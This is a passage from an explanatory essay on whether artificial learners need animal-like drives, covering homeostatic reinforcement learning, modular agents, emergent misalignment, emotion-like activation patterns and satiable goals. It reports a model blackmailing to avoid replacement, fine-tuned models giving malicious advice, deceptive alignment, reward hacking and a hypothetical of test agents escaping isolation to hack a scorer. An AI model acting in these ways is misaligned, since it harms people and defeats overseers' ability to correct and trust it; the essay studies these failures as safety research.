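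Work with robots supports the same conclusion. Man and colleagues describe experiments by Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka in which simulated robots learned to move towards light. When the researchers inverted the robots' vision, changes in the neural network's connections restored the behaviour. The robots used a form of homeostasis, but Man and colleagues say they were not vulnerable, so labelled values were evidently enough for that kind of recovery. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to regulate internal quantities that were only numbers in a program.

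### Who decides what to measure?

If numbers are enough, an engineer could treat battery charge, free memory and error rates as ordinary inputs. The best objection is that she has to know in advance which variables matter. She may fit a robot with a battery gauge and a temperature sensor but never think about dust, which then wears out its wheels. A vulnerable body responds to dust even if nobody anticipated it.

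But something can harm an animal without the animal being able to learn about it. Carbon monoxide, for example, kills people, who have no sense that detects it. Animals also depend on a list of sensors, which evolved through natural selection and has gaps. In Grove's mice, the gut sensor for sugar responded to glucose but not to fructose, which also contains energy, and fructose in the stomach triggered no dopamine release in the front of the amygdala.

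An engineer can use general measures to detect some problems she didn't foresee. If the robot tracks how far it travels per unit of charge, worn wheels will show up as a decline even if nobody thought of dust. Similarly, the digit network's accuracy on recent images revealed that something had changed without identifying the swap. These measures need a standard for comparison, such as correct labels or a record of normal performance. They can also come too late if the first sign of damage is a breakdown.

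One advantage of real consequences over readings is that they are harder to fake. A robot that learns to tamper with its battery gauge can make the reading look healthy, but the battery will still run out. A robot with a flat battery learns nothing from the experience, but its designer can learn from it and change the next robot. Vulnerability is therefore useful for *selecting* designs over many generations, as happened in evolution, but it is much less clearly necessary for learning within one lifetime.

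### A verdict for each signal

| Signal | What a machine could use instead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs that food is nutritious | Any early measurement that predicts the real outcome | Necessary job done in an optional way, when outcomes arrive late |
| Mouth and throat signals that end drinking | A flow meter, or a forecast of the final level | Necessary job done in an optional way, when the main gauge lags |
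| Steady vagal input to dopamine neurons | A constant, or a reading of overall energy | Probably an answer to a limit machines do not share |
| Hormones that broadcast need or fullness | One number sent wherever it is useful | Necessary job done in an optional way; the chemical itself answers a limit of living tissue |
| Immune signals | Damage sensors and error logs | Necessary job done in an optional way, for a machine that can be damaged |
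| Differences between the left and right sides | Nothing | Probably an accident |
| Real vulnerability | Readings of internal state, plus general measures of performance | Not shown to be necessary |

The conclusion about steady vagal input is the one most likely to change. Researchers could cut the gut branches of the vagus nerve in mice and then stimulate the remaining fibres at a constant rate. If the mice again learned to prefer the room with the running wheel, a constant signal would be enough. If they learned this only when the stimulation rose and fell with the contents of the gut, the nerve would be supplying information that affects learning about things unrelated to food, and a machine might need an equivalent.

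## Building the separated version and comparing its abilities

Engineers can test a coupling directly by building two agents that differ only in that coupling and comparing their performance. This is harder than it sounds, and the digit-network experiment lacked a suitable comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a robot should learn faster when its battery is low. She builds one robot in which low charge raises the learning rate and another in which it doesn't.

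1. Both robots need the same number of adjustable weights, the same experience and the same amount of tuning. If she spends a month adjusting one and an afternoon on the other, she is mostly measuring her own effort.
2. Both need the same information. If only the first robot receives the battery reading, it may do better because of the reading and not because of the coupling.
3. They need several needs that can conflict. A robot that only has to stay charged never has to choose between charging and cooling down.
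4. Their world has to change. In a fixed world, both robots may eventually settle into the same good routine.
5. They have to go on learning after deployment, when they are doing real work. If the engineer freezes their weights first, she can't find out whether the coupling helps with anything they would have learned later.

### Four small learners against one large one

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) met most of these conditions in a simulation. They asked whether an agent with several needs should have one learner for all of them or a separate learner for each.

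The agent moved around a grid containing four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It could see the nine squares around it and its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and drained a little with every step. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

Both versions had about 1.09 million weights. The single learner received the reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed, the fall in a drive *D* that combines all the needs. In the other version, four smaller learners each received a reward for one need only. Each gave every direction a score, and the program added the scores and moved the agent in the direction with the highest total. Here is an invented example with two needs and two directions:

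| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst learner | 5 | 1 |
| Hunger learner | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

The agent goes left and drinks. If the thirst learner's scores then drop to 1 and 1, the totals become 1 and 4, and the agent goes right to look for food. Going right also gives the thirst learner experience of a part of the grid it had given a low score, where there may be water too.

Dulberg and colleagues think this is why the four learners needed so little deliberate exploration. Programmers often make a new agent move at random at first, then gradually reduce the randomness. The longer this random period lasted, the better the single learner did. The four learners matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random period. They also settled at their set points sooner, while the single learner overshot at first.

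In a stable world, the single learner did eventually learn to reliably reach whatever set points the researchers chose. They had tuned its discount factor and then used the same value for the four learners, which if anything favoured the single one. So with four needs and no surprises, splitting up the learner saved time and tuning but didn't add a new ability.

The agents differed most when the researchers disturbed them. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The four learners kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

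However, the reward formula could explain much of this failure. The fourth level was now 15 units from its set point and nothing could change it. Suppose another level is 1 unit short. With the constants that Dulberg and colleagues used, the single learner's drive is

*D = √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 225.002*

Making up the shortage brings *D* down to 225 and gives a reward of about 0.002. The specialised learner for that need would get a reward of 1, about 450 times as much. The single learner therefore had almost no incentive left to look after the other needs, and a network of any design might have failed with that reward. A fairer comparison, which the 2022 paper doesn't include, would use a single learner that received the *sum* of the four separate rewards.

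The full version of the study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), covers a variety of environments and reports that the modular agents continued to cope as the number of needs grew. It attributes this partly to exploration and partly to more efficient use of the network. That efficiency doesn't depend on the formula, so some of the advantage might remain in a fairer comparison.

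Later work has mostly cited this result without replicating it. Yoshida and colleagues list it as evidence that modular agents are more efficient in complex environments. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses it to argue for keeping objectives separate, but acknowledges that an agent can have many drives and still receive a single number. A fixed rule can combine the drives, and the agent's state can include whatever changes their relative importance.

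Newer studies of agents with several needs address other questions. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* treats the problem as meeting many demands with one body, like a household robot that has to charge, control its temperature and do the housework. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses Keramati and Gutkin's form of reward, the network receives readings of its own internal state and, in one condition, of a partner's.

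### Separating knowledge from value

Dulberg's experiment separates drives from one another, not reward from learning. In both versions, a formula outside the network calculated the reward. Even if four learners are better than one, an engineer can't infer from that whether the formula should be part of the learner.

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* comes closer to answering that question. In its modular agent, a belief module estimates the agent's situation from its observations and previous action, and a value module uses that estimate to evaluate the next action. A "holistic" agent without this division needed much longer training to learn how much weight to give each source of information.

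This supports separating knowledge from value, although both modules still had to learn and the reward came from outside either way. The designers also knew which quantities the task depended on and built the modules around them. Someone designing a general learner can't know this for every task, and a division that suits navigation might slow the agent down on other tasks.

### Language models as a large test case

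The largest learners with an external reward are language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a separate grader scores the network's answers. For a programming task, the grader might run the code and check the output. The network has no body to feed, and its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use.

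These systems have become very capable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value could be considerably higher.

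Models have improved even faster on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player must work out the rules of an interactive environment by acting in it. People can solve all the environments, while the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it is working from. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

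These results are strong evidence that an artificial learner can write long programs and solve new puzzles without hunger, hormones or a reward system built into its network. If such learning depended on the brain's particular connections between need and knowledge, language models should have struggled much earlier.

But language models learn from text written by people who did have drives. Their curiosity and fear influenced which facts they recorded and which mistakes they warned each other about, so a model can benefit from their experience without repeating it. AlphaZero learned without this help, but it had the exact rules of its game, which an agent in the ordinary world lacks.

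The models also have no needs of their own, so they can't be used to test most of the signals derived earlier for learners with drives. A program that does software work that would take a person 16 hours never has to stop because its battery is low. Its success is weak evidence about whether a robot that does have to stop can manage without an internal-state reading or an interrupt.

### Does learning have to continue?

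Byrnes's more basic objection to using language models as evidence is that they are not AGI, because they lack the brain's continual learning. Over a year in an office, a new employee learns which client pays late and which printer jams, and this learning changes the connections in the employee's brain.

*Ways LLMs do and don't seem like the human brain* draws the same contrast. A user can teach a deployed model something by putting it in the model's context, but the effect is temporary, whereas the brain's connections keep changing during use. *Real AGI* lists learning among the capacities a system needs to count as AGI, and describes its definition as very similar to Byrnes's.

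The objection matters because a link between motivation and learning may be most useful in continual learning. An animal can't store everything that happens to it in a day, and hunger, surprise and dopamine affect what it remembers. A network with fixed weights never has to select what to store.

*Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog post about a proposed definition of AGI, gives some support to Byrnes's description of current models. It says AI is "effectively at zero progress" on long-term memory storage. The post predates the strongest models of 2026, but those also normally run with fixed weights.

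The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against the stronger claim that fixed weights prevent a model from learning anything new. The model isn't given the rules of each environment in advance, so it has to discover them as it plays and keep track of them in its context. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent suggests that managing the context well makes a large difference, and ordinary software can do some of that. It is unclear whether the same method would work for a job that lasts years, where the useful details might be scattered through millions of pages of notes. METR's tasks are too short to test this, since even a 16-hour task is only two days of a person's work.

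Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have a learner and a separate steering system too, so his objection doesn't support entangled designs. If he is right, the success of language models is incomplete evidence that separation doesn't reduce ability. A better test would give two agents a year of changing work. Both would keep updating their weights, but only one would use its needs to decide what to learn.

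### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can already change a finished model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The results show that it is hard to change one thing at a time.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a willingness to harm people. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20 per cent rate of malicious answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

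In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI obtained results similar to those from insecure code by training models on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects. When they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

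Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, which is more relevant to a separated design. A grader outside the network rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The model's conduct changed broadly, even though the grader sent only a number, which carries much less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers suggest that the network already contained a general representation of bad conduct, so the reward only had to strengthen it.

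To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many simpler patterns.

1. They compared 2.1 million patterns before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it made the model's answers malicious.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and weakened them in the misaligned models, which reduced the malicious answers.

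The most powerful of the ten corresponded to what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adjusting it is a little like switching on a mouse's thirst neurons, because a small intervention changes the response to many different situations. After the training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that fine-tuning works on something already in the network. A model's internal activity in response to a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

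Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and found a consistent effect in only two. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and across all the models the effect tended to grow with size. This makes it less likely that the problem will disappear as models improve.

The type of training data also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 became misaligned in only one of its two runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 per cent.

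Findings also differ on whether a model can learn the narrow skill without the wider change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that behaved no worse than a copy trained on secure code. On average, this copy had learned 93 per cent of the skill. But when Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules for one narrow task, they found no run with better conduct and an equally low training error. Both results could be right if learning the last few per cent of the skill causes the wider change.

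Stopping early could also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave more malicious answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. A model may therefore look safe in conversation but behave worse on tasks like those it was fine-tuned on.

Emergent misalignment shows that a separate reward function doesn't keep skills and values separate inside the learner. A grader may check only advice about cars, but training can alter any weight in the network. Training tends to strengthen a pattern that makes the rewarded answer more likely, even if that pattern also affects many other kinds of behaviour.

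Most of the open models learned to write insecure code without becoming consistently misaligned, so the spread from one skill to general conduct doesn't appear to be necessary. The mixing of internal state and perception is different, because an agent with changing needs can't avoid it. But an engineer can't prevent the spread from skill to conduct just by putting the reward code in a separate file.

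### Emotion-like patterns without a body

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found patterns that look even more like motivation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion.

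The patterns respond to meaning as well as to particular words. As the dose of painkiller a user reported taking rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern became weaker.

These patterns also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to have high ratings, and those that activated the "hostile" pattern tended to have low ones. The researchers then strengthened a pattern while the model processed some of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would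 then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15 per cent with "hostile" strengthened.

The effect extends to harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes tests in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. An early version did so 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it.

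This learner was first trained to predict human writing, and an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Anthropic reports that the patterns come from that first stage of training, while later training changes when they become active. The results therefore suggest that a system needs to represent motives to predict motivated people. They don't show that it needs motives for anything else, or that every capable learner develops emotions, with or without a body. A network that became equally capable without learning from human behaviour would be a much better test.

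The patterns also differ from a drive like thirst, which kept much of the mouse brain in an altered state until the animal had drunk enough. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such persistent activity for the emotional state of the character that Claude plays. The patterns mostly reflect the passage the model is processing or about to write, although the model can refer back to earlier text.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a related criticism. It accepts that the patterns change the model's output, but argues that emotions in animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivational state, and that Claude's patterns don't do this.

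Sofroniew and colleagues expect that language models also represent hunger and fatigue. A model could use its concept of hunger to write convincingly about a starving sailor without running low on anything itself. A robot that has to recharge would still need a battery gauge. Leaving hunger out of the reward function doesn't remove everything that resembles human motivation. If engineers train the robot's network on human text, it may still contain a pattern for desperation that affects what the robot does.

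## What leaving out human drives does to safety

A drive can affect what an agent uses its intelligence for, even if intelligence doesn't require that drive. An agent without hunger or sympathy may solve problems as well as one that has them, but it may treat people differently, and a test of ability wouldn't reveal that.

### Three categories of drive

An agent built without human drives would still have drives. Jeff Hawkins, whose writings influenced Byrnes's two-part model, argues that a copy of the cortex would have no goals and so would be harmless, like a map on a table. Byrnes replies, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, that nobody plans to build only a cortex and that a useful AGI will also have a steering system. He sorts what engineers could put in that system into three categories.

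| Category | Examples | Do people have it? | Does Byrnes expect it in AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drives needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps a pull towards human speech | Yes | Yes |
| B. The remaining human drives | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust, hunger | Usually | Only if researchers learn how they work and persuade developers to include them |
| C. Drives no animal has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

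Byrnes is unsure what belongs in category A. He thinks a learner needs curiosity early on, but an agent with only curiosity might spend its life finding patterns in clouds. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces. He expects AGI to need something similar, at least early in training, though an ordinary program that recognises human speech might be enough.

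He expects developers to combine categories A and C and to ignore B, because nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy and they can build AGI without finding out. A reward for raising a bank balance is easy to write and would work well while the agent was weak, but a more capable agent could also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. His forecast depends on developers' incentives, which laws or customers could change. But it explains why category B matters for safety even if it adds nothing to intelligence.

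### People who lack the usual social feelings

Byrnes puts social instincts in category B mainly because of people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and they understood language, science and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. He argues that anyone would call a machine with those abilities AGI. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient, SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely.

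This is good evidence that planning and physics don't require the usual amount of sympathy or guilt, since these people can plan and do physics with less of each. It is much weaker evidence about social instincts as a whole.

One problem with the comparison is that these people still have most human drives. Byrnes concedes that his acquaintances had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. He suspects that such people have the usual circuits with some of the settings very low. They also get hungry, feel pain and want things, whereas a separated design might have none of the drives in category B. Different groups lack different instincts, but the fact that people can manage without some of them is only weak evidence that a mind could manage without all of them at once.

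These people also grew up among others with ordinary social feelings, who fed them, talked to them and taught them. Their case therefore doesn't show that people would get this care and teaching if nobody had those feelings. An engineer can get round this by supplying the teaching herself, as developers do when they train a language model on human writing. A learner would then still need the teaching, but it wouldn't have to come from people who care about the learner.

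There is also a selection effect, because "high-functioning" describes only the people who did well. Even if weak social instincts made learning harder for most people who have them, Byrnes would still have met the few who managed anyway. A better study would measure ability in everyone with the trait and compare them with people from similar backgrounds without it.

Byrnes's acquaintances are also a good reason to worry about leaving social instincts out. He argues that the desire to behave ethically depends on those instincts. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you'll ask why, and no answer will move you unless it eventually reaches something you already care about. His acquaintances could correctly say what was honourable or fair, but this didn't motivate them. He also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths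 empathy that made them better at faking it to manipulate people.

Appeals to self-interest, such as staying out of prison, seem to make some of the most destructive people less destructive. An agent without social drives might likewise behave well as long as that served its interests. But that depends on people being able to catch and stop it, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

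One reader asked Byrnes whether language models count against his argument, since they are helpful in most situations even though they have no brainstem. Byrnes thinks they are too unlike a brain to be relevant. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, because they show that a machine can learn considerate behaviour from human examples and further training. But it is unclear whether that behaviour would last in an agent that kept learning for years from a reward for something else.

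### Reward code that an engineer can read

A separated design has an advantage that brains lack, because an engineer may be able to read its reward function, test it without running the agent, and change it. Suppose she writes this rule for an agent that manages a shop's money:

*reward = balance today − balance yesterday*

A colleague reads the rule and notices that it would count a loan as a gain. They test it on a made-up day when the agent borrows £10,000 and does nothing else, and the reward is 10,000. They change the rule to subtract debts, and the reward for the same day falls to zero. Human greed can't be tested and corrected this way, because a psychologist can only observe what the whole person does, and can't edit part of the hypothalamus and repeat the test.

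These tests cover only the cases someone thinks of. Under the corrected rule, the agent still earns 10,000 by stealing £10,000.

A separate reward function may not be readable, either. Developers often train chatbots with a separate reward model, which they infer from people's judgements of different answers, as Chen and Macosko describe. The reward model is usually a neural network, and an engineer can replace it but can't read it as she can read the rule about the bank balance.

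Even a readable and correct reward function does not determine what the learner ends up pursuing. Training may produce a system whose objective differs from the one the developers trained it on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this the inner alignment problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it puts on a conveyor belt. Throughout training, the belt is the only blue surface in the building. The robot could learn to seek either the belt or blue surfaces, and it would earn the same reward either way. If someone later brings in a blue rubbish skip, a robot that learned to seek blue surfaces may fill it with parcels. A reviewer who had read the reward code would have found nothing wrong.

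Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment. A system whose objective differs from the one intended might understand its training well enough to do what earns reward, but only because that serves its own objective. Its behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Emergent misalignment is a simpler example of this problem, because grading a model only on narrow answers can change how it behaves in general.

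None of this favours an entangled design, because brains have the same problem. People learn to want many things their innate drives never specified. Separating learning from motivation at least helps engineers locate the fault. If a robot throws away parcels, the engineer can run the reward code on that event. A high reward means the code is wrong, and a low one suggests the robot has learned the wrong goal.

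### Do opposing drives restrain one another?

Chen and Macosko think today's AI systems lack the "checks-and-balances system composed of many opposing drives" that evolution built in the brain. They suggest, without testing the idea, that AI may be difficult to align with human purposes because its reward function is too simple. A hungry animal that also fears predators won't search for food regardless of the danger. Similarly, perhaps an AGI that wanted money but also felt guilt would not do whatever it took to get money.

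Whether drives restrain each other depends partly on how the agent combines them. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between earning money, worth 3 units an hour, and keeping promises, worth 2. If it adds up the units, it does best by spending all ten hours on money, so its second drive doesn't restrain the first. If instead each extra hour on the same task is worth less than the last, so that *h* hours are worth *3√h* for money and *2√h* for promises, the best division is about 6.9 hours on money and 3.1 on promises.

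Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, makes a similar objection to weighted sums in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (2025). He argues that an agent with such a sum tends to maximise whichever goal is easiest and neglect the rest. *Intrinsic motivation with multi-objective reinforcement learning* (al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) provides some experimental support. The study gave agents a curiosity drive and self-maintenance goals. Agents that combined the two as a plain sum explored too much and took unnecessary risks, while agents that handled the goals by priority explored well and still maintained themselves. Both groups had curiosity and self-maintenance, so the difference came from how the two were combined.

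People have all these drives, and the drives often fail to restrain them. Chen and Macosko describe people with addictions who put up with social alienation to keep using a drug. These people presumably still dislike being alone, but that doesn't stop them. Nearly everyone can feel full, yet many people overeat.

Chen and Macosko blame a mismatch between old drives and a new environment. They compare it to the mismatch between caribou, which time their migration by day length, and the plants they eat, which grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds' migration no longer coincides with the plants' growth. A balance of drives that works in one environment may fail in another, and a powerful AGI could change its own environment very quickly.

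Some human drives also set people against each other. Byrnes's list of social instincts includes jealousy and the desire for status as well as sympathy and guilt. Loyalty to one group can make people crueller to another. An engineer who copied all of category B would get all of these drives. Even a successful copy might not be enough for safety, because laws and limited power also constrain ordinary people. In Asterisk, Marblestone hopes the brain's social rewards will offer ideas for alignment, but warns that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to superintelligence.

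A longer reward function also has more places for mistakes. If each rule independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, ten rules have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a hundred rules have about a 63 per cent chance. A good rule can sometimes limit the damage from a bad one, but only if it responds to the same situation and is strong enough. Adding drives also makes the code harder to read, which reduces the benefit of separation.

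The idea of opposing drives could still be right, since most people with ordinary social feelings avoid seriously harming others. But the evidence doesn't support adding drives just to have more of them. The useful ones respond to the harm an engineer wants to prevent and keep their influence even when another reward gets very large.

### Drives that can be satisfied

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes giving drives a point at which the agent has enough. It contrasts an agent that makes as many paper clips as possible with one that has to make 100. The second agent's penalty grows with the square of its distance from the target, so making 110 clips is as bad as making 90, much as in the homeostatic reward formula. Once the agent has roughly met all its targets, it can rest. Pihlakas thinks it would also have little reason to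 resist people who changed the targets.

An agent with a target of 100 paper clips has no reason to make a millionth, but it may still have reason to protect the hundred it has. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of clips missing, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief will empty the bin holding them. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the same as the penalty for being ten clips short. If the agent would go to some trouble to make ten missing clips, it has just as much reason to guard the bin.

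One commenter on Pihlakas's post imagined an AI that wants 100 clips but is too lazy to build a fortress around them. The AI could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that the original would be responsible for what the copy did, and that both should have other goals that the fortress would harm. He also said satiable goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

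His most useful reply for a designer was that the number of clips needn't stay at 100 once the job is done, because someone may be coming to collect them. An agent whose job ends has no reason to guard the result. Hunger and thirst are different, because an animal has to keep its energy and water levels steady for life. An agent with similar drives would always have some reason to secure its supplies, even when it had enough for today.

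Pihlakas notes that an agent would also keep attending forever to a need it can't meet. In the grid world of Dulberg and colleagues, one level stuck far from its target made the single learner lose control of the other levels.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight simulated environments for testing whether agents make mistakes such as overshooting a target or using up a shared resource. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models with text alone. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four tasks of 100 steps each and ran each task ten times per model. At every step, the model read the current levels, its past actions and the rewards they had earned, then replied with one or two numbers.

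| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far past its target |
| Divide up to ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to pursue one goal and neglect the other |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little |

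In one run with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second level whether or not it needed more, and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In a worse run, it added ever larger amounts and finished nearly 11,000 above the target. Near the end, it added 325 units in one step, which brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000 for being so far over the target.

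The task with diminishing returns produced similar mistakes. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first goal at every step from the eleventh onward. In the last step, it earned about 0.9 from those units, but would have earned about 6.3 by putting them into the neglected goal. It also lost 460 units in that step because of the imbalance. An explicit hint about balancing the goals helped, but didn't prevent all the failures.

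The rewards favoured the behaviour the researchers wanted, so the models weren't exploiting a faulty reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to continue the pattern of recent actions. They found the failures by reading the logs, and published selected examples but no failure rate. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

The bigger limitation is that both models only read about these rewards and were not trained on them. The experiment shows that telling a model it has had enough may not make it stop, but it doesn't show what would happen if engineers built satiable drives into the model's reward function. The simulated agents of Keramati and Gutkin, and those of Dulberg and colleagues, did train on satiable rewards and usually kept their levels near the targets. But their simulated worlds contained nobody to harm,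 so those experiments support satiable drives as a way to regulate needs and provide little evidence about safety.

### Pursuing the measure instead of the purpose

Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents. The agents are meant to be isolated, but they escape and break into another company's computers, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program works.

The developer wanted to find out how skilled the agents were, but the agents focused on the test score. This resembles reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended, as the boat-racing AI did when it circled for power-ups. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that optimizing too hard for an imperfect reward causes problems across many training methods and model sizes. A test score isn't a training reward, but long training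 on scored answers could teach a model that knowing how the scorer works is useful.

Giving the agents more varied drives would probably make some difference, depending on the drives. Hunger and thirst have no obvious connection to such an attack. A drive to score well that could be satisfied might help if the agents knew their scores were high enough. If they didn't, learning how the scorer worked would be a good way to find out. Curiosity might make things worse, since the agents are already looking for information.

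Sympathy or guilt seems more promising, but either would have to respond to a break-in with no visible victim. On Byrnes's account, that would require learned predictors that connect an attack on a company's computers with harm to people. People with ordinary consciences also break into computers, and they sometimes behave worse in groups than alone. So social drives might reduce the number of agents that joined in, but relying on them to prevent the attack would be unwise. Effective isolation would prevent it whatever the agents wanted.

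### A rule for leaving out a drive

Suppose an engineer designing an office assistant wonders whether to leave out embarrassment, which Chen and Macosko list among the innate aversions. She doesn't know what it would do in a machine. It might make the assistant avoid bad behaviour in case someone found out, or hide its mistakes. She should establish four things before leaving embarrassment out.

1. *What changes in people and animals when the drive is weak.* She should look at how they treat others as well as how well they learn. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which could provide some of this evidence.
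2. *Whether otherwise identical agents behave differently with and without it.* The tests should include chances to gain at someone else's expense when nobody seems to be watching. They should also run for a long time, because the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose found often followed dozens of sensible steps.
3. *Whether something else prevents the same harm.* This could be another part of the reward function or a limit on what the agent can reach. It has to work even when the agent looks for a way around it.
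4. *Whether she can still reverse the decision.* The agent shouldn't control anything important until she has seen how it behaves, and she needs to be able to stop it and retrain it.

She often won't be able to run the second test, because nobody yet knows how to build most of the drives in category B. Without that test, she hasn't shown that the omission is safe, so she should give the agent less power than if she had.

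A clean test result doesn't rule out serious misconduct. If none turns up in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that handled 1,000 similar tasks a day would cause about ten serious incidents a day.

She should restore the drive, or replace its function, if the agent without it deceives people, harms them or tampers with its measures more often than the matched agent that has it. She should first check that the difference persists in new situations after she has corrected any faults in the reward code, since those faults may have caused it. If the agent with embarrassment hides more mistakes than the one without, she should leave embarrassment out. She shouldn't wait for a difference in rates when the harm is very serious. If an agent breaks into another company's systems even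 once, she has enough reason to cut off its access while she looks for the cause.
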